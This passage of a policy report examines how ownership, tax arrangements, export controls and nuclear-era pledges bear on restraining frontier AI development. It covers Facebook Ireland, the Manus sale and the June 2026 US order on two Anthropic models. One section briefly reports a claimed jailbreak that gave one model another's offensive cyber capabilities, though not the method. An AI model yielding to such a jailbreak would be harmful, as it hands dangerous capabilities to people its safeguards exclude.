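A firm can use a dataset without keeping it in its home country. LAION-5B is a list of several billion web links with captions, and the pictures are on websites around the world. LAION assembled the list in Germany, and Stability then used copies of the pictures on rented servers. If Germany had ordered LAION to delete the list after publication, anyone who had already downloaded it could have kept using it.

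Text is even easier to move. A collection of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, and a 10-gigabit link can transfer it in around 13 hours, a short delay before a training run that lasts months. A firm can also leave the collection where it is and stream the parts it needs.

Location affects who may lawfully make the copies. European Union law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right. The British exception covers only non-commercial research. A firm that copies the same photograph onto servers in Frankfurt and London may therefore break the law only in London. Getty's case shows how a company can benefit by doing its copying outside Britain. TechnoLlama argues that broader British exceptions would attract training to the country, and so bring it within reach of British courts.

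These laws affect where a firm copies material more than what it can build. Stability needed access to the pictures, and most of the public web is as easy to reach from one country as from another.

Private records are a partial exception. A state that controls valuable data not on the web, such as the fusion research Britain may share with Google DeepMind, can refuse permission to copy it, or let researchers analyse it on a government server and take away only approved results. If the state lets a firm take a full copy abroad, it can forbid further use by contract, but it has no practical way to get the data back.

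## Legal ownership: Facebook's Irish subsidiary and the sale of Manus

Aolani would own chips in Malaysia that ByteDance's engineers use from another country. Ownership of technology can be even further removed from the people who make it, because ownership has no physical location and can be transferred with a signature. In 2010 Facebook, now called Meta, gave the rights to its technology in most of the world to an Irish subsidiary with no employees. In 2025 Meta bought Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and the Chinese government made Meta undo the purchase.

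### How an Irish company came to own Facebook's technology

A multinational group can lower its tax bill by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country own valuable technology, because the group can then report more of its profit there. Facebook did this through a cost-sharing arrangement, in which related companies split the cost of developing technology and each owns the results in its own part of the world. The U.S. Tax Court describes the arrangement in *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), a ruling on how much the Irish subsidiary should have paid.

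The arrangement took effect on 15 September 2010. The American parent kept the United States and Canada as its territory, and Facebook Ireland received the rest of the world. The parent then gave Facebook Ireland an exclusive, permanent licence to use its existing technology in that territory, along with the brand and the relationships with users and advertisers there. Facebook Ireland agreed to pay for these rights in yearly instalments.

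The two companies also agreed to share the cost of future development in proportion to the profit each expected to make from it. Facebook reported an Irish share of 44% for 2010. If the group spent $1 billion on development, Facebook Ireland would pay $440 million. In return it would own the new technology in its territory, even if every engineer working on it was in California. Facebook Ireland paid the parent more than $14 billion in royalties and cost-sharing payments between 2010 and 2016, according to International Tax Review's *The IRS takes Facebook to court over its Irish tax structure*.

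### What the rights were worth

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, argued that Facebook Ireland had paid too little for the rights, which left too much of the profit outside the United States. Facebook had valued the rights at $6.3 billion, while the IRS valued them at $19.945 billion.

Nobody sells such rights on an open market, so both sides relied on forecasts. The IRS's expert estimated what Facebook Ireland would earn with the rights and compared this with what it would earn from its best realistic alternative, which he took to be selling advertisements for a fee. He then discounted future profits to their value in 2010. The discount rate makes a large difference. At 12.5% a year, $1 billion due in ten years is worth about $308 million today, but at 17.5% it is worth only about $199 million. Facebook used both rates in its financial plan to estimate its share price.

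The parties also disputed the revenue forecast. Facebook's finance team expected just over $8 billion in worldwide revenue in 2013. Mark Zuckerberg raised the figure to $10 billion, although the company had no product or market in mind to supply the difference. The court found the forecast more reliable without the increase.

In its ruling of 22 May 2025, the court accepted the IRS's method and the regulations behind it but rejected several of the agency's numbers. *A Tale of Two Wins*, by the accounting firm Weaver, reports that this reduced the value to $7.8 billion, about a quarter more than Facebook's own figure. The IRS did better on the yearly cost shares. It had argued for an Irish share of 53.5%, and BDO's *IRS vs Facebook* explains that the court upheld the IRS's method of calculation, which raises Facebook Ireland's share. The dispute could have cost the company $9 billion in unpaid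 taxes, before interest and penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* (2025).

### Where the engineers were

"Facebook Ireland" was two companies. A holding company signed the cost-sharing arrangement. It had no employees, and its stated place of management was the Cayman Islands. Its subsidiary had 171 employees in Dublin. The U.S. Tax Court's ruling, as published in *United States Tax Court Reports*, lists them by cost centre, with 54 in user operations, 37 in support for online advertisers, and smaller groups in areas such as finance and recruiting. No cost centre is labelled engineering, though 15 people are listed under "other".

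Even if all 15 of those people were engineers, they would have been less than 3% of the 574 engineers Facebook had at the time. Most of the others presumably worked in California, where Facebook had its headquarters. Facebook Ireland didn't host its own data either, since it agreed to pay the parent cost plus 10% for hosting.

Facebook argued that both the American parent and Facebook Ireland had made "nonroutine" contributions, roughly those whose price cannot be inferred from what unrelated firms charge for similar work. The court held that only the parent had. Facebook Ireland still kept its rights, because the case was about the price of the transfer and the IRS did not ask the court to undo the transfer.

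A smaller deal shows that legal title can move while little else changes. In February 2010 Facebook acquired Octazen, whose software imported people's email contacts, by buying its Malaysian owner. In December the Malaysian company agreed to assign intellectual property to Facebook's Dublin company, with effect from the previous March. Under a second agreement, the Malaysian company was hired to develop such property for the Dublin company. Facebook's accountants appear to have recorded the agreements on 31 December and reversed the entries the same day. If an inspector had asked in June who owned the software, the December assignment would later have contradicted the answer.

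### The tax test that looks past the contract

Tax authorities take an interest when one company in a group holds legal title to property that another company developed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines on how a multinational group should divide its profit between its companies. Legal rights and contracts are the starting point, according to a passage reproduced on the reference site TPguidelines. Officials then look at which companies develop, enhance, maintain, protect and exploit the property. Tax advisers call this the DEMPE test, after the initials of the five verbs.

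For a frontier model, development would include pretraining, and enhancement would include post-training. Maintenance might mean keeping the service running, while protection covers security and patents. Exploitation would mean selling access or licences. A group could assign each of these functions to a different company in a different country, and under the test each company would be due a return for its part.

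A company can hire others to do the work and still earn much of the profit, but it has to control what they do. Under the OECD's *TPG2022 Chapter VI paragraph 6.53* (2022), officials assess whether the company can exercise that control and whether it does so in practice. A holding company with no employees would have trouble showing either. If other members of the group bear the risks, the group must compensate them too, under the OECD's *TPG2022 Chapter VI paragraph 6.66* (2022). According to Tax Notes International (2018), legal ownership "taken alone" does not determine who is entitled to the returns.

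The test reallocates profit but does not change who holds legal title. It also did not apply in Facebook's case, which fell under US rules. The Tax Adviser points out that US regulations differ significantly from the OECD guidelines on these questions. Under the US cost-sharing rules, a company becomes an owner by paying its share of the development costs.

Still, the test would be useful to someone drafting a pledge, because it separates the owner from the people who do the work. It would cover the work of Google DeepMind's researchers in London even though other Alphabet companies may own the results. An inspector could start with the documents that multinational firms have to prepare for tax authorities, which describe what each company in the group does. The inspector would need to check them, since firms write them with their tax bills in mind.

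### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that can carry out a task with many steps, such as booking a trip or screening job applications, from a single instruction. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025, building on language models that other firms had trained. Chinese state media celebrated the company as the next DeepSeek, which was misleading because it had no frontier model of its own. Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the main value of Manus lies in its agent algorithms, system architecture and "multi-model orchestration", the coordination of several models on one task. Butterfly Effect therefore had research ideas, and it also had user data.

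Manus began in Wuhan and Beijing. In the summer of 2025 it moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and dismantled its Chinese operations, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm O'Melveny. The move followed a funding round led by the American investor Benchmark Capital. On 29 December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

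China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the authorities barred Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it. The NDRC's one-line notice gave no further explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026).

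The order worked, although many had doubted that it could, because the deal had closed and Meta had already put Manus's technology into some of its products. A person briefed on the decision had told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning about similar deals and a bargaining chip for a coming summit, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported on 12 August that the Chinese technology company Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back. On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again and that its founders would continue to lead it, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in the state newspaper Global Times.

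DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus* summarizes a July Financial Times report that Manus would remain a Singapore company even after the buyback. The planned deal valued Manus at $2 billion. Tencent would become its largest shareholder without gaining control, and Benchmark would leave. The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* reports that Manus's parent raised that money in October in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital.

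The company has since started to rebuild its business in China. It is working with Chinese developers of large models and hiring engineers and product staff to make products for the Chinese market, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

### On what ground China claimed it

China acted under its rules on the security review of foreign investment, which took effect in 2021. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains that they apply when foreigners buy equity or assets of "domestic enterprises" or invest in China in any other form. In sensitive fields, including key technologies, a foreign buyer must file for review before it takes control of a company. Zhou notes that the rules define control broadly. A buyer has control if it owns more than half of the company's shares or can materially influence its business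 decisions, personnel, finance or technology.

It isn't obvious how these rules apply to a company in Singapore. Zhou says Chinese regulators look at substance over form. Manus's founders and engineers were Chinese, they had developed much of the technology in China, and the move to Singapore looked like an attempt to avoid review. O'Melveny points out that the NDRC's order referred to the Manus "project" without naming a company, apparently to reach the business wherever its owners had registered it. China Today (2026), a state magazine, defends this approach as common in security reviews around the world.

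This account of the legal ground is plausible, but it comes from lawyers and state media because the NDRC has not published its reasoning. Other founders therefore cannot tell how long China will treat a technology as Chinese after its developers leave, or how much of it they would have to rewrite abroad to change that. China's claim was relatively strong here because Manus was sold only about six months after it moved. The claim would be harder to make about a product that a team in Singapore had rebuilt over five years.

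China also considered other laws. According to O'Melveny, it could have used technology export controls or rules on sending data abroad, but neither would have let it reverse a change of ownership. A competition review would have required the regulator to publish evidence of harm to competition. The security review was faster and gave officials more discretion.

The law alone gave China little practical power over an American company's shares in a Singapore company. But two of the founders were in China, and the authorities could keep them there. Neither Meta nor the Chinese government has explained how much this affected the outcome.

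The order returned legal ownership to investors whom Beijing found acceptable. It is less clear what happened to the knowledge Meta had gained. Manus asked some users to back up and restore their data as part of the separation, which suggests that it moved its service to different systems. But Meta's engineers had spent months working with Manus's technology, and a sale of shares could not remove what they had learned.

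### What trade-secret law protects

Manus could try to use trade-secret law, or any promises in the sale contract, to stop Meta from using that knowledge. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Source code, training logs and unpublished data mixtures can all qualify. Trade-secret protection is narrower than a patent because anyone who discovers the same thing independently may use it. A laboratory that worked out for itself how to train a reasoning model after OpenAI released o1 would not have infringed OpenAI's trade secrets.

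Trade-secret law also gives employers little protection when an employee leaves with general skills. Under the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, employers cannot use trade-secret law to stop people from using experience and skills they honestly acquired in the normal course of their work. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, also from 2016, does not let a judge block someone from taking a new job merely because of what that person knows.

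The law generally lets an engineer take her skill at recognising a failing training run to her next employer. A judge could not order her to forget it, and she could hardly work on pretraining without using it.

Copied files give the owner a much stronger case. A download may leave a record of who made it and when, and the owner can compare the copy with the original and ask a court to order the copy returned. In 2017 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber, alleging that Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo engineer, had downloaded more than 14,000 files before he left. Uber settled the following year for shares worth about $245 million.

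Specific secrets that someone has memorised are harder to deal with. If a researcher remembers the exact proportions of an unpublished data mixture, the law may protect that information even though she took no document. But her former employer would have to prove that she used it, and her new team might have arrived at similar proportions through its own experiments.

Under these rules, a company in Dublin can own every trade secret that a team in California creates without being able to make the team work for it or stop its members from using their general skill elsewhere.

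### A pledge that binds only owners

Owners are a convenient target for a restraint pledge because many appear in company and patent registers, and courts can give them orders. A state could forbid its companies to buy a foreign frontier laboratory, license its models or accept title to its research. It could also require them to take legal action against anyone who copied their weights. The return of Manus suggests that a determined government can reverse even a completed purchase, at least when it has some power over the people involved.

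Facebook's arrangement suggests how easily a firm could get around such a pledge. If Ireland had promised in 2010 that no Irish company would own advanced social-networking software, Facebook could have assigned the rights to a company in another country, and the 171 people in Dublin could have kept the same jobs. If the United States had made the promise instead, engineers in California could have kept writing software for an Irish owner. Either country might have lost some tax revenue, but no engineering ability.

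A pledge that binds only owners would also miss those who have capability they do not legally own, such as Mistral's founders when they left their laboratories, firms that rent their chips, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

Drafters could close part of this gap by combining the tax test with the broad Chinese definition of control. The pledge would then cover whoever does, directs or pays for frontier training, as well as whoever owns the result, so a firm could no longer escape it just by moving title to a subsidiary.

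Broader wording, however, may give more states a claim over the same firm. In Manus's case, China could base its claim on where the technology came from, Singapore on where the company was, and the United States on the buyer's nationality. The United States also has its own powers to restrict technology exports. If only one of the three had pledged to forgo what Manus was building, the drafters would have had to decide whether the pledge still bound the engineers after they moved.

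## United States export rules on model weights, 2025 and 2026

China had to undo a completed sale to take Manus from Meta. The United States can act earlier, because its export law lets officials demand a licence before a firm sends certain technology abroad or shows it to a foreign national. It has applied that law to frontier models twice. The Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited where American firms could keep model weights and chips. An order of 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using two finished models.

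### Export, re-export and deemed export

Under American law, a firm exports an item when it sends the item out of the United States. If Anthropic copied a controlled weights file from Virginia to Dublin, that would be an export. Copying the file from Dublin to Zurich would be a re-export, and American law would still apply even though both cities are abroad. Handing the file to another company in Dublin would be an in-country transfer, which can also need a licence.

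A deemed export is the sharing of controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco shows such technology to a Canadian colleague, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Showing it to an Indian colleague in Dublin would be a deemed re-export to India. The law determines the country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and it normally exempts foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. A firm with international staff may therefore need licences for what its employees show each other, even within the same building.

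### Which weights needed a licence

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion rule, added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the US control list as category 4E091. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4's training run is five times that threshold, and Meta's largest LLaMA run of 2023 used about 1/180 of it.

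The threshold could rise over time. BIS (2025) exempted any model that took fewer operations to train than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with fewer would not need a licence. The exemption is reasonable, since a foreign rival could download an equally good model for free. But better methods keep reducing the number of operations a developer needs, so the exemption would have been hard to apply. A firm could ask BIS to confirm that its model was exempt.

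BIS also did not restrict the publication of model weights. An American firm could have posted its weights online for anyone to download without a licence, but would have needed one to send the same file privately to a Swiss company.

Category 4E091 covered weights but not research ideas or know-how. An engineer who explained an unpublished training recipe to a British colleague would not have been exporting weights. BIS did treat such recipes as sensitive, requiring data centres with a special authorisation to protect proprietary training techniques as strictly as weights.

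The rule also applied to weights a firm trained abroad on chips subject to American export law. If ByteDance had trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it would have needed an American licence to copy the weights, or any fine-tuned version it later made, to China.

BIS could hardly have detected such a copy being made, so it warned cloud providers. A provider that helped train a controlled model for a company from a country not on a list of trusted countries was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes this as an attempt to close the gap that let Chinese developers rent computing power.

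### Headquarters mattered more than address

The rule required a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world, but it had a broad exception for firms with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan. These firms could keep weights in most countries if the facility met strict security standards. The exception did not cover facilities in China, Macau or countries under US arms embargoes. If a firm's ultimate parent was outside the United States and the 18 partners, BIS would normally refuse a licence.

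| Who would receive the weights | Outcome under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Paris office of an American firm | Allowed in a secure facility |
| Zurich office of an American firm | Allowed in a secure facility, though Switzerland was not on the list |
| Swiss firm in Zurich | Licence needed, probably refused |
| Paris office of a Swiss firm | Licence needed, probably refused |
| Beijing office of an American firm | Licence needed; the exception did not apply |

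A Google researcher in Zurich could therefore have worked with the weights, while BIS would probably have refused them to a Swiss company in the same city. Hosting an American laboratory thus gave a state's own firms no better claim to the technology.

BIS waived the deemed-export licence requirement for "permanent regular employees" of firms headquartered in the listed countries, so a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at Anthropic in San Francisco could have continued to work with the company's model weights.

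BIS also allowed authorised data centres to let customers abroad query a model. It did regulate connections that could carry out the weights file within six months, which had to be narrow, well-secured interfaces. For a two-terabyte model, that means any connection faster than

(1.6 × 10¹³ bits) ÷ (1.58 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1 million bits a second.

This is 10,000 times slower than a 10-gigabit link.

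### The caps for a firm with 100,000 chips

A firm could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres around the world without a licence for every shipment. In return, it had to limit how much of its computing power it placed abroad. For an imaginary American firm with 100,000 identical chips, the limits would have been as follows.

| Location | Share of the firm's computing power | Number of chips |
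|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 50,000 |
| All other countries together | At most 50% | At most 50,000 |
| All countries outside the list together | At most 25% | At most 25,000 |
| Any one country outside the list | At most 7% | At most 7,000 |

The firm could have put 50,000 chips in France, or 25,000 in France and the rest spread across at least four countries outside the list. An American firm would have needed about 514,000 chips in total to match the 36,000 that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia.

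BIS measured the shares in processing power, so a firm with a mixture of chips could have sent more of the older ones abroad. Suppose that half of the 100,000 chips were Nvidia B200s and half were older H100s. On BIS's scale, a B200 scores about 36,000 and an H100 about 15,800. The firm could have sent all 50,000 H100s and about 14,000 B200s abroad. That would have put 64% of its chips outside the United States but only half of its processing power.

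The caps would not have kept frontier training in the United States. In France, 50,000 B200s running at 40% of their peak speed could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in just over four months. Even 7,000 of them could reach 10²⁶ operations in about six months. BIS therefore added a separate condition barring authorised firms from training controlled models outside the listed countries.

That condition had a large exception for fine-tuning, which could use up to 25% of the operations used to train the original model. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, this would be 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the threshold above which a model was controlled. A firm could therefore have done much of its post-training in Singapore, for example.

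The caps applied to chips that the firm, its parent or its subsidiaries owned. A developer that rented all its computing power, as OpenAI did in 2024, would have had no cap of its own, though its cloud provider might have had one.

### A rule that stayed in law without enforcement

Firms had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the US Commerce Department announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule. The new administration considered the rule harmful to American innovation and told officials not to enforce it.

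The rule's legal status was unclear after that month, although people often say the department rescinded it then. The department wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but used "initiated" in the PDF version. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, the rule was still legally in effect a year later because the department had not completed the steps needed to repeal it. BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The scheme formally ended only with the November 2026 rule on remote access.

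In the meantime, a firm that sent controlled weights abroad could have been breaking a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to act on a violation. A foreign government that read only the American regulations would have wrongly thought that weights were controlled in practice.

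### The order of 12 June 2026

A month after the GAO decision, the Commerce Department imposed a much stricter control on two Anthropic models. Claude Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations. Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model with more safeguards, for general use.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as a ban on access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those Anthropic employs. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

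A legal alert in the National Law Review calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. According to the alert, checking passports at login would not have been enough, because a company's sales software or coding tools may send requests to the model automatically, and a foreign employee could therefore use the model without opening it. American customers lost access to the models because Anthropic could not easily separate those customers from other users.

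The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) reports for CNN that Amazon had found a method that it said gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor, previously known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the government had given it only verbal evidence.

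Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address a jailbreak, which works equally well for an American criminal. The restriction makes more sense if the government mainly feared foreign intelligence services. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports wider concern in Washington that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. Even so, the ban covered every foreigner, including British and Canadian staff whom Anthropic had already vetted.

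The government eased the order after two weeks. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He did not mention Fable 5 in the letter. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

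Lutnick wrote in his second letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the department gave up the power to impose a similar order.

The government also asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he supported extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

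### Whether using a model exports it

The order raised the unsettled legal question of whether a firm exports a model's weights when it lets people abroad use the model. When someone in London sends a prompt to a server in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia, and the user receives only text. If export means sending a controlled item abroad, the firm has not exported the weights.

BIS had reasoned similarly about chips when it advised that renting out computing power was not an export. The Diffusion rule also distinguished between moving weights, which required permission, and letting foreigners use a model, which authorised data centres could do. Reading the June order as an ordinary control on weights would therefore have been a sharp change of policy.

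The opposing argument is that a control covering only the transfer of weights would miss much of the danger, because a foreign intelligence service with remote access to a model could ask it to find weaknesses in a power company's software. Lutnick's letter of 30 June appears to reflect this view, since it said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, and most of Anthropic's customers had only ever used them remotely.

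Two narrower legal grounds would not require treating every query as an export. A model's answer could contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a restricted component, and sending it abroad could then be an export. GAO notes that American law also lets the government restrict some high-risk activities of American citizens and companies. Officials could use that power to stop a firm from helping a foreign military, whatever the status of the weights. Neither ground obviously covers a British engineer at Anthropic who uses Fable to correct ordinary code.

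Anthropic complied, and the order ended after 18 days, before any court had settled whether using a finished model is an export. The November 2026 rule does not settle this either, because it deals with remote access to chips. A restraint pledge should therefore avoid the word "export" and say directly whether it covers remote use.

### What the order did to an overseas office

The order reached Anthropic's London office at 10:21 p.m. on a Friday, so most staff there would have noticed the change on Monday morning. They would have had the same colleagues, contracts and internal documents as the week before, and would have kept any knowledge of how to run a large training job.

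Non-American staff lost access to the company's two best models. The order applied by nationality, so an American in the London office could apparently still use them, while a British colleague in San Francisco could not. Export law normally exempts permanent residents of the United States, but Anthropic did not say whether this order did. The lawyers' alert warns that indirect use may count too, so Americans may not have been able to run requests for their colleagues.

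The order's effect on researchers would have depended on their work. Those testing Mythos 5 for dangerous behaviour would have had to stop or hand the work to American colleagues. A team preparing data for a future model could have continued with older tools. The order named only two models, and it is unclear whether it would also have covered a successor trained on their outputs.

Microsoft had similarly, but voluntarily, kept an early version of GPT-4 from its researchers in Beijing. The June order was compulsory and affected staff from close American allies.

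The Diffusion rule's exemption for regular employees would have let Anthropic's British staff work with the weights themselves in the company's American offices. In June 2026 they were not even allowed to query the model. Britain could do little to help them in either case, because its authority over the company's British office does not let it order a server in Virginia to answer requests.

The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. The order would also have stopped its British staff from continuing this work, because they are foreign nationals under American law. A host state that depends on a foreign firm's models to check whether frontier AI is dangerous can therefore lose that ability because of another government's decision.

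### When models do part of the research

Losing access to a chatbot would have been an inconvenience for a researcher in 2023, but Anthropic's figures suggest that the loss would be much greater now. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

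These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate who led the research. The share of code Claude writes is also a poor measure of the share of work it does, because people still decide what to build and check the result. If a job takes an engineer ten hours by hand but three with Claude's help, losing Claude makes the job take about three times as long, even if Claude had written nearly all the code.

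She would have lost less than that under the June order. She could still have used Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and might have finished the job in four or five hours. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have done far more damage. The same order would have done more damage in August than in February, because Claude was doing more of the research by then.

Staff could fall back on open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once staff have a copy and the chips to run it. The best of these are less capable than the leading closed models, so an office relying on one would be at a disadvantage but would still have a capable assistant.

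An overseas office keeps the know-how its researchers remember, whatever headquarters does. But if they do most of their experiments with a model's help, part of their skill lies in directing and checking that model, and they can practise it only while they have access to the model. An inspector who found 200 experienced researchers in London would need to ask which models they could use before estimating what they could build.

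### Whether a frontier firm could leave the United States

An American firm might respond to such orders by moving abroad, but there is a strong argument that a frontier firm could not take enough chips, money and intellectual property with it to stay at the frontier. In another dispute with the government, Anthropic sued the Pentagon for labelling it a "supply chain risk", according to Geo News.

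Moving advanced chips out of the country is an export, so the government could refuse a licence. Most of the data centres that frontier firms use are in the United States, and many belong to cloud companies that would have to obey American law. The firm could try to buy new chips abroad, but suppliers depend on American software and equipment, so the government could press them not to sell to it.

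The president could also block transactions with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Large international banks need access to the American financial system, so they would probably refuse to serve a firm under such a ban. The firm would then struggle to pay its staff, let alone finance a new cluster.

Weights and code are easier to move, but the firm would have trouble hiding the transfer. If a company with no large cluster released a frontier model abroad, investigators would want to know where it came from, and they could prosecute executives who had arranged the transfer. Moving hundreds of employees would also attract attention long before the firm was ready to operate elsewhere.

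If this argument is right, firms have little to gain from threatening to leave over a proposed regulation. The government would also find it easier to keep a firm in the country than to nationalise it, because seizing private property generally requires Congress's approval.

The June order showed that the government could impose a control on a named model in a single evening. This considerably weakens the objection that weights faced no effective export restriction after the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule, and that a firm could lawfully have copied its models to Europe.

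A firm could also move its headquarters to Europe and continue to rent American data centres. This would probably be easier than moving everything, but it would defeat the purpose, because the United States could still order the cloud provider to cut the firm off. The November 2026 rule shows that the United States is willing to restrict remote access to computing.

The government would probably object if a frontier firm tried to leave the United States, even for an ally such as Canada, although it is willing to let Nvidia sell some chips to China. Chip sales bring profits to American companies and make foreign customers dependent on American technology. Losing a leading AI developer would do neither and would be harder to reverse.

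A slower departure is harder to rule out. Today's clusters will be out of date within a few years, so a firm could gradually place more of its new chips abroad and let its American ones age. The Diffusion rule's 50% cap would have limited this, but nobody enforced it. The government could still intervene when it noticed the trend. The firm would also need a host country with enough electricity, enough money, and enough independence to resist American pressure, and few countries have all three.

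The most convincing reply is that Category 4E091 would not have stopped a researcher from resigning, moving to Paris and using what she knew. The founding of Mistral shows how valuable that can be. A mass departure would be more visible and might lead to new restrictions, but a few people leaving each month probably would not. Departing researchers would still need computing power, and a team that left an American laboratory for Mistral would have to work on a much smaller scale.

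## Nuclear pledges and plants: West Germany in 1954 and Urenco's technology abroad

A restraint pledge limits what a state may do itself, whereas American export rules limit what a firm may send abroad. The most developed examples of such pledges concern nuclear weapons. In 1954 West Germany promised not to manufacture atomic weapons "in its territory", but three years later its defence minister signed a secret agreement that could have led to making them elsewhere. Later treaties used broader wording. Governments have also found a way to let a country host a uranium plant without learning how to build one. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, uses this arrangement in the United States.

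### What "in its territory" left open

West Germany made its promise as part of the settlement that ended the Allied occupation and brought it into NATO. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer undertook "not to manufacture in its territory any atomic weapons, chemical weapons or biological weapons" (German History in Documents and Images, *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty*, 1954). He also accepted supervision by Western European Union (WEU), a defence organisation of seven states.

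Adenauer's text renounces only the manufacture of atomic weapons, although the archive's editors write that West Germany also renounced their development and use. The protocol treats any part or material "especially designed for, or primarily useful in" an atomic weapon as a weapon itself, but excludes equipment and materials for civilian purposes or scientific, medical or industrial research. West Germany could therefore keep its laboratories and physicists, and build reactors. According to *The Federal Republic of Germany*, a chapter in a book on NATO, the country had inherited enough know-how to continue the wartime research programme but lacked the raw materials.

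The drafters used numbers where they could. West Germany could build submarines of up to 350 tons, and the definition of nuclear fuel included uranium enriched above 2.1%. Most power reactors now use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, so the limit would have covered ordinary reactor fuel without the civilian exception. The WEU's council could update the definitions without a new treaty. A pledge on AI would need a similar way to update its definitions, because better methods keep changing what a given number of FLOP can produce.

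British officials later tried to work out why the drafters had limited the promise to German territory. Their findings are in the UK Foreign Office's *German Chancellor's Undertaking Not to Manufacture Atomic, Chemical, or Biological Weapons* (1966), a confidential paper since published by the National Security Archive. They concluded that the text, on its face, did not rule out making weapons in another country or importing them. Adenauer had set no territorial limit when he spoke at the conference. A working group then turned his statement into the formal text, apparently without keeping records.

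The officials' best guess was that the group had borrowed from an earlier plan for a joint European army. A British minister told Parliament in March that, under that plan, "strategically exposed areas" such as West Germany could produce atomic weapons only with unanimous approval (Hansard, 1954). The French parliament rejected the plan that summer, but the drafters were used to thinking in terms of areas. West Germany had no overseas territories, so a ban on its own soil may have looked complete. The officials doubted that anyone at the conference had meant to let it build weapons elsewhere.

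A separate control applied to imports. The WEU's Arms Control Agency checked how many weapons each member's forces held, wherever the weapons came from. In November 1954 an MP asked whether the treaty needed an explicit limit on German stocks of atomic weapons, and Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, said that the existing protocol was adequate (Hansard, 1954). But the agency could count only weapons that German forces held, so West Germany could apparently have helped to build a bomb that stayed in a French depot.

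### The talks with France and Italy

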